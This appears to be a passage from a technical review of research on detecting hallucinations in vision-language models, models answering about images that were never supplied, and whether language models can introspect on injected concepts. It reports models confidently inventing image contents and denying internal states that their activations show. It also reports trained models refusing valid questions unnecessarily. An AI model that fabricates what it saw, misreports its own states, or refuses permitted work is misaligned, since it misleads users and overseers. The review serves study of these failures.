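The detectors miss different hallucinations, so combining them helps. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on captions for another 5,000 images and added the measures in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC was:

| Measures included | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and Global-Local Similarity | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
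| + Negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

The full combination reaches an AUROC of 0.89, which is 0.20 above position alone. Internal Confidence adds 0.05 despite being a poor detector by itself, which suggests that the image tokens contain information the other measures lack. The gains vary between models. SVAR and PAS add much more to position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, while Internal Confidence and the output-based measures add little in Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. All these classifiers use position, so a prompt that changes the order of objects would probably hurt their performance too.

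### HaloProbe

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) built a detector that handles position separately from internal activity. They first checked whether the model attends more to the image when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones. In layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did on average, but at most individual positions, attention to the image was as high or higher for hallucinated objects.

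This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose early words place more attention on the image than late ones:

| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Share of words that are early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.12 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.112 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.13 | 0.09 | 20% | 0.098 |

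Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones in both positions but less on average, because most of them come late, when attention is lower. First mentions also receive more attention than later ones, and models usually mention a hallucinated object only once. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

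This suggests that position and repetition explain much of the attention gap that Jiang, Chen and colleagues found in the same layers of the same model. But the measurements differ somewhat, because Zohrabi and colleagues used only the 20 most attended patches.

HaloProbe has two parts. The first is a small neural network that estimates the probability f that an object is real. Its inputs include how strong and how concentrated the attention to the top patches is, separately for each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads, and how confident the model's output is. It also receives the word's position and repetition count, but the researchers balance the training data so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common for any given position and repetition count. These surface features therefore can't predict the label on their own. The second part estimates the probability g that the object is real from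 position and repetition alone, using the natural data. Bayes' rule then gives

p = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g)).

An f of 0.3 means the internal signals suggest a hallucination. If 90% of objects at that position are real, p is still 0.79. At a later position where only 60% are real, the same f gives a p of 0.39.

To measure what each kind of feature contributes, the researchers replaced the others with random noise. The AUROC figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

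| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and output confidence | 0.828 |
| Attention and output confidence | 0.921 |
| All | 0.935 |

Adding internal features to the surface ones raises the score by 0.118, and nearly all of the gain comes from attention. But attention patterns also reveal a word's position, which could account for part of the 0.921. On data where real and hallucinated objects were equally common at each position, position alone would score 0.5, but the first part of HaloProbe still scored 0.877. This is strong evidence that the pattern of attention across heads contains information about hallucination beyond position, even though the average over heads contains little.

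Zohrabi and colleagues did not report a test with a blank image, so their results don't establish that the detector's information comes from the picture. The attention pattern may partly reflect which object the model is naming, which would help the detector if, for example, the model invents spoons more often than it invents people.

The HaloProbe paper also tests an unusual combination, with hallucinated objects from early positions (10 to 30) and real ones from late positions (110 to 130). HaloProbe classified 62.3% correctly, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way, but this is far below its 90% accuracy on ordinary captions. In such cases g pushes the detector toward the wrong answer, because it rates early objects as probably real. An operator who changed the prompt could in principle re-estimate g and keep the first part.

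The surface features also help when the detector is used to correct captions. When GPT-5 removed the objects that HaloProbe had flagged, the share of LLaVA captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%. When HaloProbe ran without the surface features, the share fell only to 37.4%.

### Controls for a new detector

A new detector should pass several tests before anyone concludes that it responds to the image:

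| Test | Expected result if the detector responds to the image |
|---|---|
| Compare it with position and repetition | It clearly beats both and still works among words at the same position |
| Delete earlier sentences, or replace them with filler | Scores change little |
| Replace the image but keep the caption and labels | Performance falls to guessing |
| Edit one object out of the image | That object's score changes much more than the others |
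| Ask for small objects first | Performance holds up |

A blank image may disrupt a detector simply because it is unlike the training data. *To See or To Please (2026)*, a study of how VLMs answer questions about images, also uses random noise and a photograph that contains none of the objects in the question. The photograph is the more useful addition because it is an ordinary input that provides no evidence for those objects.

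*VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these controls to a detector that combines evidence from the image tokens with a comparison between support from the image and support from earlier words. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.780 with shuffled image patches and to 0.714 with a blank image. The detector therefore uses the image, but 0.714 is well above chance, so part of its score has another source. Position is an obvious candidate, and the study doesn't include it as a baseline. A third test, prefix removal, lowered the AUROC only to 0.839. This test drops the term for earlier words from the formula but leaves the hidden states unchanged, so it can't replace Chen and colleagues' deletion test.

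The labels also need checking. Wang and Lai (2026) found in *CLOSE* that 127 of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions were miscounts. For example, CHAIR counted "seated" as a seat and "no dog" as a dog. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to filter out words that don't refer to objects in the image, and their main results held.

Finally, a detector should do better than asking the model directly. Wang and Lai gave the model only the image and the question "Is there a [object] in this image?" The probability of "yes" separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A word's position in the caption can't affect this result, because the model isn't shown the caption. Adding a probe on hidden states raised the range to 0.92 to 0.96, so the hidden states provided some additional information.

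Hasanebrahimi and colleagues got a much worse result with the same question, correctly classifying only 68% of objects in a balanced test, compared with 79% for VisER. However, they used only the yes-or-no answer, and LLaVA answers "yes" too often. A researcher who uses the probability of "yes" can set a stricter threshold. In Wang and Lai's experiments on COCO, asking the question during captioning and rewriting the rejected objects made captioning take 7% to 25% longer.

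## Answers about images that were never supplied

Chen and colleagues' grey-image test used captions the models had written from real photographs. In a mirage, the model writes the whole answer without an image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues named this error in *Mirage* (March 2026). They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its account of a real input. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself, though its answer can still be correct. For example, a model asked about a chest X-ray that failed to upload may describe clear lungs, and the patient's lungs may be clear.

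### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0 has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. Asadi and colleagues sent the questions to each model with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

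The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Chat apps reported missing images more often than the programming interfaces used for the main test, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the mirages back.

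GPT-5's rule is broad and counts a bare one-word answer as a mirage even if it describes nothing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini the same instructions and compared its verdicts with human labels. GPT-4o mini caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages. The test used black and mismatched images, and some of the false alarms were descriptions of the image the model had actually received, which can't happen when there is no image. The Phantom-0 rates are therefore probably too high, but by less than the 48% figure implies.

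### Correct answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks with the images removed, and computed

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks. These scores aren't corrected for lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the microscopy questions in MicroVQA correctly without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. If every question has five options, random guessing gets 20% right, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the score to 57%. Guessing has a larger effect on yes-or-no questions. A model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 63%.

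The text of some benchmarks reveals a lot about the answers. Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed both the leading vision-language models and the average radiologist. It also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays showed, although it can't process images. A detailed description is therefore poor evidence that a model has formed anything like an internal picture.

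In other benchmarks, the text gives almost no clue to the answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in an image. Accuracy was 94–98% with the image and 50–57% without it, where guessing gives 50%. Yet even when "unknown" was offered as an option, six of the models almost never chose it without an image, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

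### Worse scores when told to guess

In another experiment, GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without images under two sets of instructions. The first didn't mention that the image was missing. The second added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower under the second set on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it fell in 23, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

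This difference is odd if the model simply picks the most likely answer to the question, because the question is the same in both cases. Asadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 has two modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text. Otherwise it behaves as if an image were present, and describing that image brings in associations it doesn't use when it guesses.

The result may also have more ordinary explanations. The added text contradicts the prompt's instruction to answer from the image, which may cause some refusals or badly formatted answers. Models may also have seen benchmark questions in training, and an unusual extra sentence could make those questions harder to recall. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which is consistent with such exposure. A useful control would be to ask the model for a best guess and a reason without mentioning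 the image.

Asadi and colleagues measured only answers, and they call their account of the mechanism inferential. A difference in hidden states between the two conditions wouldn't show that the account is right, because any change to a prompt changes the hidden states. It would be better evidence if the hidden states during a mirage resembled those from a real image of the same content, and if the resemblance weakened when the model was told to guess.

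### Rates in newer models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs, including some newer ones, with four versions of each input: the right image, a wrong image of the same type, a wrong image of another type, and a black image. It reports mirages as a share of all inputs, so a model that always answers scores 75%, because three of the four versions are unsuitable. Dividing a score by 0.75 gives the share of unsuitable images that led to a mirage.

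| Model | Share of all inputs | Share of unsuitable images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.9% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% |

These rates are not comparable with those from Phantom-0, because the models did receive an image. The judge also looked only for expressions of uncertainty, so it counted a confident, accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, measured how the choice of judge affects the mirage rate. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 75% with a judge of this kind and 45% with a judge that also received a caption of the image. On black images alone, the rate with the second judge was still 74%.

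In *OneScene-Bench* (October 2026), Suhas, Das and colleagues asked models 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs without supplying the photographs, and counted explicit refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B refused none. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether two views were consistent and 293 of 300 about which of two objects was closer to a third, but only 21 of 700 counting questions. It evidently doesn't follow a general rule of refusing whenever an image is missing.

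The prompts required answers in a fixed format, which discourages refusals. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar demand for a direct answer raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 90%. The fixed format can't easily explain Gemma's pattern, since all three types of question had one, but the other models' zeros may not hold in ordinary conversation. The same wording can also have opposite effects in different tests. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised mirage rates for nearly all of Asadi and colleagues' models, to between 90% and 100% for most, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 45% to 31%.

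### Probes for mirages with an image present

A model may also ignore an image that it does receive. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the hidden states of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They had each model answer questions from three benchmarks with and without the image, then labelled the with-image answer by comparing the two:

- **Mirage:** both responses give the same answer in similar words.
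- **Non-mirage:** the response without the image expresses uncertainty or says that the question can't be answered.
- **Ambiguous:** the model answers confidently without the image, but the two responses differ. The researchers left these cases out.

The labels only roughly indicate whether the model used the image. If a model's default answer for a car's colour is red and the photograph shows a red car, the model may read the colour from the photograph and still give the same answer without it. The non-mirage label doesn't depend on the answer the model gives with the image. In effect, the labels mostly record whether the model would attempt the question without an image.

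A probe could predict such labels from the topic or style of the question. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. Without the image, a model sometimes declined one version but answered another. The researchers then paired one mirage response with one non-mirage response for the same image and nearly the same question. This gave 164 examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen. A larger dataset, with 406 examples for Ovis and 1,356 for Qwen, also included unpaired responses.

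They trained four kinds of probe: a linear probe on one layer, a small neural network on one layer, a linear probe on all layers joined together, and a linear probe on the difference

Δh = h(with image) − h(without image).

As a baseline, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the with-image response. The table shows per cent accuracy for the three benchmarks combined, with probes on the residual stream. For the detectors trained on pairs, the researchers used balanced test sets of other examples, on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

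| Detector | Ovis, pairs | Ovis, all examples | Qwen, pairs | Qwen, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the response | 64.9 | 75.7 | 52.2 | 72.8 |
| Linear probe | 72.2 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| Small neural network | 72.8 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 72.7 |
| All layers joined | 64.0 | 68.6 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| Difference | 91.8 | 92.1 | 77.4 | 84.4 |

With all examples, the word baseline beats the linear probe in both models, by 4 points for Ovis and 14 for Qwen. The test sets weren't identical, so the smaller gap may not be meaningful. With pairs, the linear probe leads by 7 and 9 points. Ben-Levi and colleagues say the probe beats the baseline for every model, benchmark and part of the network. Their appendix has one exception, where a probe on Ovis's feed-forward outputs scores 63.3% and the baseline scores 66.7%, but that dataset has only 18 examples.

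The probes' lead over the baseline on pairs is the best evidence for a signal beyond wording, but it is modest. The baseline uses only the response, while the hidden states also contain information about the question and the image, so a fairer baseline would include the question. The researchers also used test scores to choose the best of three ways to average the hidden states. For attention outputs, they reported the best test score across all heads and layers, which is riskier. On a 100-item test, the best of 1,000 independent heads with no signal would score about 66% by luck. Averaging over several test sets, as they did, reduces this effect, but the best linear probe on Qwen's attention outputs still reached only 64.3% with pairs from all three benchmarks.

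The difference probe has by far the highest scores, but its input may partly contain the labels it is meant to predict. The paper doesn't specify which response the model processes in the run without the image. Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code and report that each run includes the response the model gave in that condition. If the original experiments did the same, h(without image) is an average over the words that determine the label, such as "I can't see an image". A small Δh would also point to a mirage, because that label requires two similar responses. The score of 92% would then reveal little about the model's activity when it has the image. The probe would also have little practical use, since anyone who has run the model without the image can read whether it declined.

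Ahmed and colleagues also tried a version that processes the same with-image answer in both runs, so the wording can't distinguish them. It separated suitable images from black and mismatched ones with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.897 for the released method. The hidden states therefore respond to whether an image suits the question. But this task is different from Ben-Levi and colleagues' and probably easier, so the result doesn't validate their scores.

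### Spurious images or textual bias

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In a spurious-image mirage, the model forms a false internal representation of visual content and answers from it. In a textual-bias mirage, it answers directly from patterns in the text. Removing give-away clues from training questions might reduce textual bias but would not obviously stop a model from forming false images.

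As evidence, the researchers report that linear probes trained on pairs were more accurate on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, than on MMMU-Pro or the medical exam benchmark MedXpertQA. For Qwen, the accuracies were 72%, 58% and 57%, respectively. They think this is because VQA-RAD contains mostly spurious-image mirages, while the other two mix both kinds, which makes the signal less clear. They also report that GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirages as ones a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

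The third piece is the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI), which measures how much the question alone helps the model towards the correct answer a:

PHI = log p(a | question) − log p(a | "What is the answer?").

With natural logarithms, Ovis's average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro means that the question text typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. The average was 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question text makes the correct answer less likely. VQA-RAD also had the strongest negative correlation between mirages and PHI, at −0.36.

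But the benchmarks differ in other ways. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice, so the prompt contains the correct answer, which may raise PHI even if the model has no knowledge of the subject. VQA-RAD covers a narrower range of images and questions, which could make its labels easier to predict for reasons unrelated to false images.

One of the paper's experiments also fails to support the hypothesis. If the two kinds of mirage have different directions, a probe trained on questions that need the image should work better on similar questions than on the rest, but it scored 58.0% on questions that need the image and 58.2% on those that don't. A probe trained on questions that don't need the image scored 61.4% and 60.0% on the same two sets. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that what people need an image for differs from what a model needs it for, and they introduced PHI for this reason.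 They didn't report probes trained separately on high-PHI and low-PHI questions, which would have been the natural next test.

It is also unclear what a false image would consist of. Without an image, there are no image tokens, so any invented visual content must be in the hidden states of text tokens. A text-only model can also represent a red car in such states. To show that a mirage is visual, researchers would therefore need to find a pattern in those states that also appears when the model processes an image of a red car, but not when it only processes text about one.

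Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their central claim as correlational and the two kinds as a hypothesis, although they state both more firmly in their abstract. They argue that steering can't validate the probes because a mirage with an image present can't be detected from the output. But if, with no image supplied, adding the probe's direction made the model answer more often and subtracting it made the model decline more often, the direction would at least affect the behaviour that defines the labels.

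### Checking the image before answering

A system can also prevent mirages without knowing how they arise, by checking whether the image suits the question. Miah and colleagues' method, TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), does this with a separate CLIP vision network. At each layer, it finds the ten image patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. For a suitable image, this average tends to rise more in the later layers. The final score is

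0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late average + 0.15 × (late − early average) + 0.10 × slope across layers.

The method correctly sorted 83.5% of inputs into suitable, mismatched and blank. It wrongly accepted 10% of the unsuitable images, or 7.5% of all cases. Final similarity, which compares the whole image with the question, separated suitable from mismatched images with an AUROC of 0.824 on its own, compared with 0.814 for the full score, so the layer-by-layer part adds little. The method did no better than chance on chest X-rays paired with questions about a different chest X-ray, with an AUROC of 0.497.

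It is unclear whether a VLM's own hidden states work better for this task than a separate image encoder. In Miah and colleagues' comparison, a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden state at the end of the prompt scored 0.903, well above TC-LIA's 0.825 on the same inputs. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, which included black images, similar probes scored 0.85 to 0.87, while SigLIP, another separate image encoder, scored 0.92.

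### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to discourage mirages. In theory, the best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them by

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H is entropy. If the question alone makes one of two answers 90% likely and the image settles the matter, the gap is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the question gives no clue. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them.

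The training method TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence) first trains the connector between the vision network and the language model to tell a question's correct image from wrong ones. It then trains the language model on each question with the correct image, a black image and two kinds of wrong image, and teaches it to decline unless the image is correct. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell to 0.4% on black images but only to 24% on wrong images of the right type.

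The results depended on which kinds of image the training included. When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only correct and black images, it declined every black image but produced mirages for 92% of the wrong ones. Training with correct images and wrong ones of the same type generalized better, cutting the mirage rate on wrong images of another type from 25% to 5%. Training with correct images alone raised the overall rate from 45% to 96%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images didn't help either, leaving the rate at 77%.

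Trained models also unnecessarily decline some questions about valid images. Across four training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25% of these questions, compared with 7% before training. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most unnecessary refusals. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44%, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%. An operator can reduce refusals after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut refusals on valid images from 29% to 10% but raised the mirage rate from 6% to 10%.

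## Whether a model can report the source of its own content

A user could ask a model whether it saw something or made it up, but the answer is informative only if the model can't look it up in the conversation. The models could do so in Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair task, where all six scored perfectly on their own words in the immediate test while those words were still in the context. These scores also overstate the models' ability, since a model that claimed every word as its own would score the same. In one version of the task, Gemma 3 12B claimed all of its own words but also about half of the experimenters'.

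In the delayed version, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before the questions, all in the same conversation. On average they correctly attributed 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones, or 57% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. Without feedback they tended to attribute words to the experimenters and recognised only 38% of their own. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the others. The pairs should still have been in the transcript, so most of these errors look like failures to use available information. However, the experiment used the software's default context length, which a long conversation may have exceeded. Either way, the task measures how well a model uses a transcript and can't show whether anything inside the network marks a word as self-generated.

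### Concept injection

Concept injection avoids this problem by adding content to the hidden states that appears nowhere in the text. The experimenter knows what the content is and that it didn't come from the input, and can check the model's report on both points. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the method on nine Claude models. The direction for a concept c is

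v = h("Tell me about c.") − average h for the same request about other words,

where h is the hidden state just before the reply. Injection is ordinary steering with this direction. Meanwhile, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A reply counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept. Otherwise it could have written about bread for a while and inferred the injection from its own text.

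Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Lindsey also tested whether the models confuse injected concepts with text. While a model read a sentence, Lindsey injected an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. The models could usually repeat the sentence when asked to, and name the injected word when asked what they were thinking about. All did well above chance, but the Opus models did much worse when the prompt no longer told them to answer immediately. Lindsey suggests that the two requests activate different attention heads, perhaps with earlier heads retrieving the text and later ones the concept.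 This would separate the two kinds of content when a question specifies which one to report, but a model describing a picture isn't told which kind to report.

Another experiment comes closer to reality monitoring. Lindsey asked the model which word a sentence brought to mind, but filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model typically answered that this was an accident. When Lindsey had injected "bread" into the hidden states before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect. Lindsey concludes that the model compares the word with its earlier activity, which indicates what it had been about to write.

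Another possible explanation is that the injection changed how the model represented the sentence, so that "bread" became a fitting response to it. The model's report would then depend on how well the word fit, rather than on any record of an intention. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still transcribe the sentence, but a model might copy words correctly even if its representation of their meaning had changed.

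### A bias towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), this happened in the experiments in *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey had checked for this bias by injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

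In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and used control questions that more closely resemble the real one. Detection reached 54% and 32% at the best layers, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials, respectively. But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where the self and other-model rates differed clearly, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At the layers where the rate for the first-person question stood out, the control rates stayed below it, so part of the effect survives the controls, though the raw detection rates overstate it.

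Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the simplest form of the objection, that some concepts happen to point along a single "yes" direction. For pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detected, they injected the difference A − B and its opposite, B − A. If only one direction mattered, at most one could trigger a detection, but in 23% of pairs both did. This rules out a single "yes" direction, but the model may still tend to answer "yes" whenever its hidden states are unusual.

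Asking where an injection occurred avoids the bias. Rubin and colleagues injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had been altered. The model was right 90% of the time when they injected at the first layer and 38% of the time at layer 6, compared with 11% for random guessing. But the injected vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, and at the first layer such a change may have much the same effect as garbled input.

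Early in training, when the model still answered at chance, a linear probe found the altered sentence in 98% of trials. The probe reached 37% even in a network with random weights. A correct answer may therefore require only an obvious trace that any transformer would carry forward, which is weak evidence that the model has access to subtler facts, such as whether it recalled a date or guessed it.

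### Detection without identification

A model may detect that a concept was injected without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses reflected common, concrete words rather than the injected concept. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%.

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Detection barely changed, but for injections in the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. When the injection continued, wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names could take over 40. They conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that continued injection then pushes it towards the right word. If so, the ability would be of little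 use for confabulation, because a user warned that something is odd still wouldn't know which object in a caption is invented.

Macar and colleagues likewise found that detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms. In their account, early features respond to many kinds of injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". This resembles the default refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where signs of a known name suppress the default tendency to decline. The detection mechanism seems to develop in training after the base model. Base Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo could tell the two cases apart only after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies.

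### Signals that the answer contradicts

The opposite failure also occurs, where a model answers "no" although its hidden states indicate an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on what it had stored from the earlier tokens. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they applied the logit lens around layer 60 of 64, "yes" was much more probable after an injection than without one, and the last few layers then removed most of this difference.

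Changing the prompt made the signal affect the model's answer. When the researchers added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without an injection. Macar and colleagues got a similar result by removing a direction associated with refusals from the Gemma network, which raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. Chat training may therefore teach models to deny having internal states even when their activity contains evidence of an injection.

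However, the effect of prompts is hard to predict. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had changed its weights, so its answers don't show that it can tell what was done to it. Injections also shifted its answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, and in several conditions this shift was larger than the one for the question about injection. So some of the apparent detection could be a general effect of injections on uncertain answers.

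Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, its preferences carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a maximum of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this needn't contradict the claim that detection ignores content, because a concept can leave a lasting trace without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't exclude this.

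### Injection or prompt

All these tests compare injection trials with undisturbed ones, so a model could pass by detecting anything out of the ordinary. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but its hidden states were left alone. The concept in these trials came from the input, so a model that tracks sources should report the input as the source.

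Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the usual test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injection on trials where the prompt had been manipulated instead. This may be partly because the question offered no way to report a manipulated prompt. When the researchers added that option, Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Both results are consistent with a general sensitivity to unusual states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel don't conclude that models can't distinguish injections from manipulated prompts, and they expect that training could teach them to.

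They also set a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent something about its own states. A simple rule that reports tampering whenever a hidden-state vector is unusually long could detect injections perfectly without meeting this standard. The standard may not matter for detecting confabulation, since such a rule would still be useful if it worked on a model's natural errors.

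### Telling an image from a caption

VLMs have two kinds of input to keep apart, and the better ones do this well. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 VLMs an image with a caption that described something else, then asked what was in one of the two. They scored each model by

selectivity = (T − N) / (T + N),

where T is the number of answers from the requested source and N the number from the other one. A model with 90 answers from the right source and 10 from the wrong one scores 0.8. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to 1, and only InstructBLIP scored below 0.

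The models use two cues to tell the image from the caption. One is explicit markers, since many VLMs place special tokens around an image and the prompt can label the caption with the word "Caption". The other is that image tokens differ numerically from word tokens as soon as they enter the language model, where a linear probe could separate them without error. Removing the markers from three of the best models lowered their selectivity but left it above zero. Swapping the image and caption markers also lowered it, but didn't make the models treat the image as the caption and the caption as the image. They still answered questions about the image well, but their accuracy on questions about the caption fell to around chance, presumably because a caption without its label looks like any other text in the prompt.

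Hua and colleagues nevertheless reversed the reported source almost completely by training two vectors and adding one to the image's markers and the other to the caption's. This drove Qwen2.5-VL-32B's selectivity close to −1 across a broad range of layers. The source the model reports therefore depends on information that an experimenter can change without changing the content. But this information is attached to tokens in the input. An object that a model invents has no input tokens of its own, so success on this task doesn't imply that the model could recognise the object as invented.

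### Seen or thought

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, combined the two lines of work by injecting concepts into VLMs while varying the image. The model had to fill in three fields: the main object it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. The injection at one token is

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v,

where v is a concept direction of length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the hidden state. For a "thought", the researchers injected at the tokens that open the reply and at every token the model then wrote, so the concept was absent from its processing of the image and the question.

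They used 150 concepts. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of the trials that had one. In 34.7%, it also named the concept correctly and did not list it as seen. It falsely reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one, and random directions of the same strength produced no reports. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the other 100 gave 33.0%, close to the 34.7% for the full set.

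Steering alone could produce the right word, so the researchers repeated the injection and asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the exact concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about an injected thought. The difference is large, but the two questions may favour different kinds of word even if the model's access to the injection is the same. None of the other five VLMs showed this advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of the injections but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than when asked for the first word that came to mind. LLaVA-1.5 didn't follow the instructions for the comparison.

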